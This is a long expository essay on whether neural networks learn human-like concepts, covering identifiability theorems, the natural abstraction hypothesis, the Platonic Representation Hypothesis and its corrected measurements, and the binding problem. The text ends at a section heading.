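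The problem was already familiar in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover signals from mixtures of them, such as two voices from the recordings of two microphones. If each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, and the voices are not Gaussian, ICA can recover them, though not their order or original volume. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this generally fails when the mixing is nonlinear and the samples are independent of one another. A camera's conversion of a scene into pixels is nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues say their main addition is an explicit way to construct factors that are completely entangled with the originals.

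The theorem allows a network to encode size and hue, since the pair (a, b) contains all the information in (s, h). A linear probe could read off the size as (a − b)/√2. But the data don't determine whether the network itself treats size and hue as separate variables. This matters when it has to vary one while holding the other fixed, or construct a combination it has never seen.

The theorem does not rule out success in practice either. It covers arbitrary generating processes, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real ones may have structure a suitable bias could exploit. The bias must lead the learner to choose one of the solutions that fit the data, and the world must have the structure that makes this choice correct. This resembles the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, but with a proof that the data are insufficient. In both cases, though, the missing constraint could be very general.

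To see how much existing biases helped, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of artificial or simple pictures whose true factors they knew. They used six versions of the variational autoencoder, each with an extra penalty meant to separate the factors. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. These results are what one would expect if the data don't determine the factors, although all six methods belong to one family and learned from single pictures without context.

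### Time, pairs and interventions

A set of hidden factors is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, up to some stated transformation. Reordering or rescaling the factors is harmless, because a network that measures size in inches has learned the same concept as one that measures it in centimetres. To make the factors identifiable, researchers add a condition that the rotated pair would violate.

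One possibility is to use change over time. Suppose that hue has variance 4 and size has variance 1 in footage from the morning, and that these variances are swapped in the evening. The covariance between a and b is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the morning and −1.5 in the evening, so a and b are not independent at either time. Only size and hue are independent at both times, so a learner that looks for factors with this property can reject the rotated pair.

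Hyvärinen, Hiroaki Sasaki and Richard Turner proved a general result of this kind in 2019. They assume that the mixing is smooth and invertible, and that the learner observes an auxiliary variable alongside each picture, such as the time. The factors must be independent given that variable, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways. The learner trains by distinguishing real pairs of picture and auxiliary variable from shuffled ones, and recovers each factor up to order and an invertible change of scale. Raw video comes with timestamps, so this requires no labels. But size and hue must vary differently over time, and independence given the time is a strong assumption for a kitchen scene.

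Pairs of pictures can help in a similar way. If two pictures show mugs of the same size but different hues, they share size but differ in both a and b. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that training on such pairs can separate the factors that always stay the same within a pair from those that change. It recovers the unchanged factors only as a block, so they can remain mixed together. The theorem fits self-supervised methods that match altered views of an image, where the designer's choice of alterations determines which factors stay the same.

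What if every factor changes a little from one picture to the next? Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider this case. LeJEPA is a joint-embedding method that pulls together the representations of two related views and prevents collapse by pushing the overall distribution of representations towards a standard Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues assume that the hidden factors are independent standard Gaussians and that each pair of views follows

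z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between views. They prove that if the representation is exactly Gaussian, has as many dimensions as there are factors, and brings the two views as close together as possible, then it equals Qz. Here Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof depends on how quickly different functions of the factors change. With ρ = 0.9, a linear function of the factors has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views, a purely quadratic one has 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic one has 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the views less similar, and training to align them removes it. Rotation leaves the similarity unchanged, because a and b change in the same way as size and hue. So the theorem guarantees that a linear probe can read the factors, but it doesn't determine which pair is basic.

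Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same between views, the Gaussian is the only one for which every optimal solution is linear in this way. They tested this on pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian process, the representation recovered up to 95% of their variance. When the angles came from an arm reaching for targets, it never recovered more than 50% overall. This is a problem for applying the theorem to ordinary video, because people and animals also move with purposes. They argue that large-scale factors tend to be Gaussian because they sum up many small ones, but acknowledge that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the real factors are Gaussian.

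Other assumptions can replace the Gaussian one. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) puts no constraint on the overall distribution of the factors and instead assumes that the errors in predicting them are Gaussian. Under further conditions, a predictive learner then recovers the factors up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). An affine map can also mix size with hue, so the rotation problem remains.

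*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the rotation by looking at which parts of the picture each factor affects. Suppose the picture shows a plain disc instead of the mug, and 100 pixels lie inside the disc whatever its size, while another 300 lie inside it only when it is large enough. Hue affects all 400 pixels, but size affects only the outer 300, which makes 700 dependencies in total. Each rotated factor changes both size and hue, so each affects all 400 pixels, which makes 800. A learner that prefers the simplest description, meaning the one with the fewest dependencies, will therefore choose size and hue, even though the data alone can't distinguish them from the rotated factors.

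Zheng and colleagues start from a representation that is already correct up to a rotation, such as the one LeJEPA learns in a Gaussian world. They assume that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and that the effects of different factors on a variable don't systematically cancel out. Under these conditions, minimising the number of dependencies of variables on factors recovers every factor up to order and sign, a stronger guarantee than earlier theorems give for such methods. But a factor counts as affecting a pixel if it does so in any appreciable share of scenes. If a mug and a knife can each appear anywhere in the picture, their positions can both affect every pixel, so the first assumption fails at the level of pixels. It suits scenes with a fixed layout much better.

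Interventions are another way to tell the factors apart. Suppose someone repaints all the mugs so that h = 2, while their sizes vary as before. In terms of a and b, the repainting changes both factors so that they always sum to 2.83. A learner that assumes each intervention acts on a single factor therefore has good reason to prefer size and hue to a and b. In 2023 von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that a learner can recover factors up to order and scale, even if the factors influence one another. The proof assumes data from two different interventions on each factor, each of which cuts the factor off from its usual causes. The learner must know which sets of data form a pair, but not which factor each pair concerns.

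Babies constantly intervene by dropping and squeezing things, which a network trained only on video does not do. Klindt and colleagues suggest that a robot's actions could serve as interventions for a model that receives them as input. But few real actions change exactly one thing. Picking up a mug, for example, changes its position, its orientation and usually the level of the coffee.

### When objects are identifiable

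In a scene with a small red mug and a large blue one, the learner also faces the binding problem, because it has to group the factors by object. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, give conditions under which a learner can do this without labels. They assume that each object has its own block of hidden factors and that a smooth, invertible process turns all the blocks into an image. Two further assumptions concern how objects make up the image:

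- Compositionality means that in any given scene, each pixel depends on at most one object.
- Irreducibility means that nobody can divide an object's pixels into two groups that depend on separate information. Seeing how one part of a mug changes tells you something about how the rest changes.

Brady and colleagues prove that a model which is itself invertible and compositional will then recover the objects. Each block of its representation corresponds to exactly one object, up to the order of the blocks and an invertible transformation inside each. The model therefore separates the red mug from the blue one, but it may still mix together the size and hue of each mug. The objects don't have to be independent, which matters because mugs are often near kettles. Compositionality applies scene by scene, so the objects can move around, unlike in the example of the mug and the knife.

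Irreducibility is an attractive definition of an object. It is close to the common motion that four-month-olds seem to use to identify objects, and it gives reasonable answers in some awkward cases. For example, two mugs glued together would count as one object.

The other assumptions exclude much of ordinary vision. If a mug casts a shadow on the table, the pixels in the shadow depend on both the mug and the table. If a cereal box completely hides the mug, the mug's position behind the box doesn't change the picture, so no function of the picture can recover that position. The theorem therefore applies to separating visible things in a still image, not to whether a learner will expect a hidden object to go on existing. The model must also be compositional, which ordinary training losses don't require. Among the existing object-learning models that Brady and colleagues measured, those closer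 to being invertible and compositional recovered the true objects better. Slot Attention, a network with a separate "slot" for each object, is part of this line of work.

### Does next-token prediction recover concepts?

The results so far concern images and other continuous signals. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theorem about language models. They assume that text comes from a set of hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment. Each concept has a limited number of possible values, and concepts may influence one another in any pattern without loops. If c stands for the values of all the concepts, x for the context and y for the next token, then

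p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c),

where the sum runs over all possible values of c. This equation contains a strong assumption, which is that once you know the concepts, the context gives no further help in predicting the next token. But if an unusual surname appears early in a story, it helps to predict the same surname later on. The model can accommodate this only by treating the surname as one of the concepts.

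A language model computes the probability of each token from the match between two vectors, its representation of the context, f(x), and a vector for the token. The logarithm of this probability is the inner product of the two vectors minus a term that is the same for every token. Subtracting the log-probabilities of two tokens removes this term and leaves a linear equation for f(x). If the model has enough tokens with sufficiently different vectors, the equations determine f(x) completely. Liu and colleagues then substitute the true probabilities from their model of text and obtain

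f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b.

The bracket lists the logarithm of the probability of each possible combination of concept values, given the context. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. The representation is therefore a linear mixture of these logarithms.

This would explain several well-known observations about language models. If two contexts differ in only one concept, such as gender, the difference between their representations depends only on that concept. So "man" minus "woman" should roughly equal "king" minus "queen", and adding this difference to a representation should change only the gender. This would also explain why linear probes work so well on these models.

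The claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests, partly because the matrix A generally cannot be reversed. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁷, or about 134 million, combinations, but a language model's representation typically has a few thousand dimensions, so A must compress the list enormously. Liu and colleagues leave unmixing individual concepts to future work. Like most identifiability results, the theorem also assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and successful training.

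The remaining conditions are harder to judge. The approximation requires the context and next token together to reveal the concepts almost completely, so that ε, the probability that the most likely combination is wrong, is close to 0. It also requires that different tokens, taken alone, lead to similar conclusions about the concepts. To check whether ε is close to 0 in real models, Liu and colleagues used the outputs of 27 probes to calculate a stand-in for it, and got about 0.75. They conclude that the error term is negligible, because it is proportional to |log ε|, which is only 0.29 at this value. But |log ε| is small here because 0.75 is fairly close to 1, and the theorem needs ε close to 0. The check therefore gives no real support for the condition, though it doesn't show that the condition fails, because, as they caution, the stand-in isn't an estimate of ε itself.

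Liu and colleagues' main experiment is also indirect, since nobody has a list of the true concepts behind real text. They took 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one respect, such as male–female, country–capital or singular–plural. For each set, they computed the average difference between the two words' representations and separately trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sides. As the theory predicts, each classifier aligned with the difference for its own concept much more than with the others. This held in several families of models, and when they used separate halves of the data for the differences and the classifiers. However, the same pattern would appear in any representation that encoded these contrasts along separate directions, whatever the reason.

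Attempts to extract the concepts without labels did less well. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features, each ideally with a single meaning. They looked for the feature that best matched each of the 27 concepts. On a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the average correlation was between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on the method. The correlation was above 0.9 for pronoun–possessive but only 0.32 to 0.51 for thing–part and 0.35 to 0.60 for small–big. Being part of something and being bigger than something are relations, but 27 concepts are too few to conclude that relations are harder to extract in general.

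Liu and colleagues add that text is unusual data because people compress the world into their own concepts before writing about it. Human minds are therefore part of the process that generates text, so a model that recovers the factors behind text may recover human concepts. This argument would not apply to a network trained on raw video.

### From hidden factors to human concepts

All these theorems have the same form. If a process with hidden factors z generates the data and certain conditions hold, the learner recovers z up to a stated transformation. To conclude that the learner has acquired human concepts, we must also assume that z consists of the concepts people use. We can't prove this mathematically, because z is whatever the person stating the theorem takes it to be.

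In a simulation the premise is easy to satisfy, because a programmer chose size and hue as the factors. Real scenes come with no list of factors. When a potter fires clay, it shrinks and changes colour at the same time. If a learner could only change the kiln's temperature, some blend of size and hue could look to it like a single factor, and the learner would be right about the world it acts in. People separate size from hue partly because they can do other things to pots, such as paint them.

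Many concepts, such as "mug", are regions in the space of factors rather than factors themselves, and several different boundaries might serve prediction equally well. A network could therefore recover the height, width and handle of every vessel in a kitchen, each in its own unit, without dividing mugs from bowls where people do. These results tell us even less about relations. The theorem about objects covers separating a mug from a table, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will represent the mug as being on the table, or use the same representation of "on" for a book on a shelf.

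Agreement between networks doesn't supply the missing premise either. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls a model statistically identifiable if training always produces the same representation, up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the factors that generated the data. The paper shows that the inner layers of some common kinds of model, including generative language models, are nearly identifiable in the statistical sense. Two training runs could therefore produce nearly the same representation without it matching those factors. Agreement would be stronger evidence of a match if very different learners converged on the same summaries of the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

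The premise can also be true of some concepts and false of others. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) examined representations of celebrity photographs that people had labelled for 40 facial attributes. For the most recoverable attributes, a moderate number of the representation's main dimensions captured almost everything, but the average over all 40 was lower. The attributes also differed markedly in how much could be recovered at all, although the training and the pictures were the same for all of them. Training had helped, since the representations did better than those of networks with random weights.

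## Does the world itself push different learners towards the same concepts?

A network and a child could arrive at the same concepts, despite having different biases, if the world offered both of them the same useful summaries. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary that throws away most of the detail of a system but keeps what helps to predict the rest of the world. The hypothesis has three parts:

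1. The world abstracts well. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself carries nearly all the information that matters at a distance.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of learners, including neural networks, converge on roughly the same summaries.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, many kinds of learners could converge on summaries that people don't use, so networks would agree with one another but not with us.

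### What makes temperature a natural summary

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Even if we treat them as tiny balls, describing them exactly takes six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for velocity. But predicting how hard the air pushes on its container, or whether it will warm the room, takes little more than its temperature and pressure. Every collision magnifies small differences in the molecules' motion, so the exact state of one region soon becomes useless for predicting a distant one. Temperature and pressure remain useful because they depend on the total energy and the number of molecules, which collisions leave unchanged.

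Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this example into a definition. They consider a gas in a fixed container, where the temperature also fixes the pressure if we know how much gas there is. A latent is a variable that a learner's model uses to explain its observations but that the learner doesn't observe directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas, and let Λ be the temperature. Λ is a "natural latent" over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

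- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know the temperature, the state of one region tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either region alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, so for redundancy Wentworth and Lorell require that little uncertainty about Λ remains after seeing any single region Xᵢ. They write this as H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the remaining uncertainty and ε is small.

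Suppose Alice's and Bob's models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may contain different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he has, if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, each region determines it, so it is information that the two regions share. Bob's latent must contain all the information they share, because the regions are independent given his latent. His latent therefore determines hers. For the converse, Bob could use the complete state of the first region as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice is then guaranteed that his latent determines hers only if the first region determines hers. The same argument applies to the second region, so her latent must satisfy redundancy. It also follows that any two natural latents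 over the same observations determine each other.

Ordinary objects may fit the same pattern. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system in which part of the state persists over some period while the rest loses all trace of how it started. The part that persists is then approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. If someone photographs a mug in January and again in June, its shape and the chip in its rim will be the same, but the tea in the first photograph won't help predict the tea in the second. A learner that needed to predict one photograph from the other would therefore have a reason to represent the mug's lasting features.

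Many systems have no exact natural latent, though. One example is a pair of coins that land the same way three times in four. All four combinations of heads and tails occur, so any quantity that can be worked out from either coin alone must be a constant, and a constant can't explain why the coins tend to match. An exact natural latent exists only when the observations are independent apart from something they share, which each of them fully determines.

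Where a natural latent does exist, the theorem guarantees a translation but not a shared way of dividing things up. One learner might represent a mug by its size and hue, and another by the two blends from the previous section. Their latents are equivalent because each pair determines the other. The translation may also be very complicated. If Bob tracks every molecule in a region, his latent determines the region's temperature, but he may never work it out. The theorem also applies only if Alice and Bob already agree on which parts of the world count as X₁ and X₂.

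Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect learners to use natural latents as well as contain them. A natural latent carries the least information of any mediating variable, so a predictor with limited capacity would tend to represent it. They present this as an intuition rather than a theorem. It seems right for gases, where the alternative to temperature would take far too much capacity, but it is much less obvious that one way of sorting crockery would save capacity over another.

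### Could a better predictor have stranger concepts?

Suppose a predictor had enough computing power to simulate a kitchen as quantum fields, the basic ingredients of the world according to current physics. It would predict that the mug stays on the table without needing to represent mugs or tables. An observer who knew how could calculate the mug's position from the state of the simulation, but the predictor itself wouldn't use that information.

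No real learner could do this for a kitchen, or for anything nearly as large. But the example raises a problem for the assumption that learners will become more human-like as they improve. People rely on coarse summaries partly because they can't remember or calculate much. A learner that could remember and calculate more might do better with finer summaries, so its concepts could become more like ours as it approached human ability and then less like ours as it passed it.

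Even learners with the same limits may have several good abstractions to choose from. Someone can sort containers by material to predict which will survive a fall, or by capacity to predict which will hold a pint. People who live with much the same kinds of object also divide them differently. Barbara Malt and colleagues reported in 1999 that speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese grouped 60 everyday containers by name in quite different ways, although they largely agreed about how similar the containers were. A weaker version of the hypothesis can allow for this by claiming only that the world offers a fairly short list of useful abstractions, from which different learners choose.

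Many concepts also depend on human bodies and interests. A mug is a vessel that suits a human hand and a hot drink, and a weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want where it is. A learner could know everything about the biology of plants and still not have the concept of a weed. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but would recognise it at once as a distinct kind of stuff. On this view, the world makes certain abstractions available, and experience determines which of them a person has. This is a good reply for snow, but it doesn't work for weeds unless the learner also models the people who dislike them.

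AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care about this question because instructions and values are made of human concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth suggests that most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, comes down to natural abstraction. Yudkowsky had described AI thought as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth argues that if this is right, a superhuman system might have no accurate equivalent of our concept of a human being, or might be able to express it only in a very long and complicated way. Researchers could then hardly train the system to pursue human welfare, and they couldn't reliably read its intentions from its internal activity. Wentworth thinks near-certainty of disaster would be reasonable in that case, but he gives only about a 10–20% chance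 that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is milder than the passage Wentworth quotes. He expects an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find that it has distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern possible actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI that has nothing like effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". This view is more plausible than either extreme, but it makes everyday objects hard to classify, because a mug's persistence is a fact about the natural world, while it counts as a mug largely because of what people can do with it.

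### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can test the third part of Wentworth's hypothesis by comparing networks that were trained separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Here, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks would be recovering the world that produces them.

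The units of two networks don't correspond to one another, so Huh and colleagues compare which items each network treats as similar. Their main measure takes n items and finds the k nearest neighbours of each item in both representations. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The comparison between a vision model and a language model uses pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. With k = 10, the vision model picks out the ten pictures most similar to a photograph of a mug, and the language model picks out the ten captions most similar to that photograph's caption. If three of those captions belong to pictures the vision model picked, the photograph scores 0.3. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, on average.

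Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from one another. They then compared vision models with language models and found that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models. CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, matched language models more closely than other vision models did, but less closely after further training to classify photographs.

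They also review experiments in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi showed in 2015 that the combined networks can work well, even when one network had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. This is evidence that the two networks' representations are similar and that one network's later layers can use what the other's early layers produce.

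Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might converge. The more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them, which leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks can represent more functions, so each is more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one. Networks' bias towards simple functions would narrow the possibilities further. The first reason is the most persuasive, but the agreement it predicts need not come from the world. If people choose the tasks, networks may converge partly because they all have to be good at what people care about.

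It's also unclear what the networks are supposed to be converging on. Huh and colleagues describe it as a representation of the probability distribution over the events in the world that produce the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. Huh and colleagues do offer something more definite for one family of learners in a simplified world, where the similarity between the representations of two events approaches, up to a constant,

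log [P(A and B) / (P(A) P(B))].

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, is large when two things occur together more often than chance would predict. If 5% of scenes contain a mug, 4% contain a kettle and 2% contain both, the two occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, so the quantity is log 10, or about 2.3. A learner of this kind would place mugs close to kettles because both appear in kitchens, even though a kettle is not a kind of mug. So even if learners converged perfectly on this target, they might not sort things into kinds as people do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what representations converge to.

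### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows two ways in which larger networks can look more alike than they are. The first comes from width, the number of dimensions in a representation. With many dimensions and few examples, even two sets of random vectors will appear related on some measures, and some comparisons in this literature use eight times as many dimensions as pictures. The second comes from depth, the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 30-layer networks have 900 chances for a good score, while two 10-layer networks have 100.

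Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show how high the score can get when there is no real relationship. If τ is the level that only 5% of these scores exceed, and s is the score for the correct pairs, the corrected score is

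(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

For example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20 if shuffled captions reach 0.25, but 0.39 if they reach only 0.02.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as the original work. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the numerical similarities among all the pictures with those among all the captions. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A further test suggested that the models place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

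Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They call this a refinement, because networks that matched on every distance would also match on neighbours. They find that global convergence "largely disappears", though some may remain, since a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero. Their finding means that much of the earlier evidence for a shared overall geometry came from the way researchers measured it.

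*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two questions. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so either difference could explain why their results differ. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure connects all 1,024 items in each representation using 1,023 links with the smallest possible total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counts how many links the two trees share.

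After the same kind of correction, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than chance would predict. Agreement generally increased with the size of the models, as it did for neighbours. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link when the two models disagreed about its length. If d and d′ are the two lengths, each scaled to its own representation, the credit is

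exp(−|log d − log d′| / t),

where a smaller t is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the credit is about 0.91 at t = 1 and 0.39 at t = 0.1, but practically nothing at t = 0.01. At these three settings the local measure kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value on average, and the global measure kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

Some loss was inevitable, because this weighting can only lower a score. It is more informative that the advantage of larger models also faded as the test became stricter, both locally and globally. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which things are related rather than on exact distances. Their evidence about distances is convincing, but their evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and with 1,024 items these links make up at least half of the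 tree. It's therefore unsurprising that the local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

### How much do pictures and words agree?

A score can be far above chance and still be low. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found a best score of 0.143 on the Wikipedia data between DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, and Qwen3-8B, a language model. This means the two models shared, on average, about 1.4 of each item's ten neighbours. Two vision models reached 0.538 on the same pictures, and two language models scored around 0.5 on the captions.

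Vision and language models agreed more when the captions were better, scoring above 0.3 with captions that people had written to describe the pictures. This was higher than the score for CLIP, which is explicitly trained to match pictures with text, though a newer model of that kind scored higher still. So a learner that has had only images and one that has had only text can agree to a fair extent about what resembles what, but much less than two models of the same kind do.

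The captions also affected the trend the Platonic hypothesis depends on, which is that more capable language models agree more with vision models. Sophia Koepke and colleagues had found that this trend no longer held among newer language models. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models and found that, on the Wikipedia data, the models' agreement with DINOv3 had only a modest correlation, 0.46, with their scores on a broad test of knowledge. With long, detailed captions the correlation was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after another language model had shortened those captions to about a tenth of their length, so length wasn't the main reason for the increase. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematics problems.

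Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists when captions are clean and informative. That is good evidence that pictures and words share structure. But, like other text, a caption such as "a chipped mug beside a kettle" already reflects how people divide up the world, so part of what the vision model matches is a human description.

### Why agreement among networks is not agreement with people

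Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even if two networks treated exactly the same pictures as similar, we still wouldn't know what their internal states represent. They draw on a problem that Fodor raised about the mind. Suppose a pattern of activity usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when she sees a horse in poor light. Correlation can't explain why the pattern represents dogs rather than dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, because the pattern correlates with both. A second network that responds the same way doesn't help, because it will make the same mistake about the horse.

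Some theories hold that the content of a state depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what internal states do when a network performs a task. This is good advice even if their philosophical theory is wrong, and it fits the distinction between decoding and use. They also cite the Aristotelian results as a sign that the problem has practical consequences, but the results are only loosely connected to the problem. Gröger and colleagues correct for chance similarity, and two networks could agree far beyond chance even if both responded to a mug's glaze instead of its shape.

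Shared training makes that kind of common error more likely. The 204 pairs in the studies by Gröger, You and their colleagues come from only 12 language models and 17 vision models, which belong to a handful of families. All the vision models are transformers, a type of network most language models also use. Only two of the five vision families, the masked autoencoders and DINOv2, learned from images alone, while the others were trained with category labels or captions at some point. The pictures come largely from the internet, and the people who took them chose what to photograph and usually put it near the middle. If networks like these agree, the cause could be the world, the architecture, the labels or the habits of photographers.

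*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) provides some direct evidence about how training affects agreement between models. It ranks standards of agreement from strictest to weakest and concludes that the training procedure and objective determine which ones independently trained models reliably meet. The way people build the learners therefore partly explains why they agree. A better test of natural abstraction would use more varied learners, including people.

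The closest comparison with people so far comes from brain imaging. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used functional MRI recordings from eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs. For each person, they trained an encoder to turn brain activity into a short list of numbers that stayed the same when the person saw a photograph again. They then treated each list as a point in space and searched for a rotation that would map one person's points onto another's, using only the points' overall arrangement. The two people had seen different photographs in this part of the experiment, so the search had no matching pairs to guide it.

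Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen and that were not used in training. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method identified the other person's response to the same photograph 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Making the rotations for all eight people consistent with one another raised this to 82%.

People's visual responses had more in common with one another's than with those of four neural networks. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues trained a linear map from each network's final layer to each person's brain data. This time they provided matching pairs, which should have made the task easier. The best network, a small version of DINOv2, picked out the right photograph 51% of the time. When the map could do little more than rotate the representation, no network exceeded 29%.

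The comparison is somewhat biased against the networks. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used the same type of encoder and training objective for every brain, and they acknowledge that this may account for some of the agreement between people. They also tested only the final layers of four fairly small models, although Herbst and colleagues found that networks tend to agree best at earlier layers. Even so, the experiment illustrates how learners of one kind can agree closely with each other and less closely with learners of another kind. The agreement between people also doesn't show that the world alone produced it, because people share a visual system shaped by evolution.

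Nearest-neighbour scores also provide little evidence about concepts of entities and relations, even when they compare a network with a person. In the comparisons of vision and language models, each picture and each caption is represented by a single list of numbers. Two networks could both place a photograph of a mug on a table near other photographs of breakfast without either representing the mug and the table as separate things.

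## Do networks trained on unlabelled images represent separate objects?

A network could represent that a picture contains a mug, a bowl, something red and something blue without representing which object is red. This is the binding problem, which Greff and colleagues illustrated with the apple and the pear. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) turn it into a measurable quantity in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*.

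Suppose a collection of pictures contains two kinds of scene, equally often:

| Scene | Features present (red, blue, mug, bowl) | Objects present (red mug, blue mug, red bowl, blue bowl) |
|---|---|---|
| Red mug and blue bowl | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue mug and red bowl | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The list of features, F, is the same for both scenes, so it can't tell them apart. The list of objects, O, can. If Z is a network's representation of the picture, the binding information it contains beyond the features is

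I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. Here H(O | F) is one bit, because knowing the features leaves two equally likely scenes. A network that records only features scores 0, and one that keeps each colour with its shape scores 1.

Huang and colleagues measured this in vision transformers, the type of network behind most of the results below. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers that initially includes its position, and updates these lists layer by layer. It usually has one extra list, the summary token, for the whole picture. The summary token contained less than half of the binding information, while the patch lists together contained almost all of it. The patch result is not very impressive, because the pixels also contain all of the information, and Huang and colleagues used a trained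 probe to extract it from the patch lists.

Losing this information can cause errors in describing images. Huang and colleagues asked a vision-language model to describe one cell of a grid of shapes. Its output was "a triangle with an X inside", which merged shapes from two neighbouring cells. Such errors became much rarer when the researchers gave the model each cell as a separate image.

### Building the objects in

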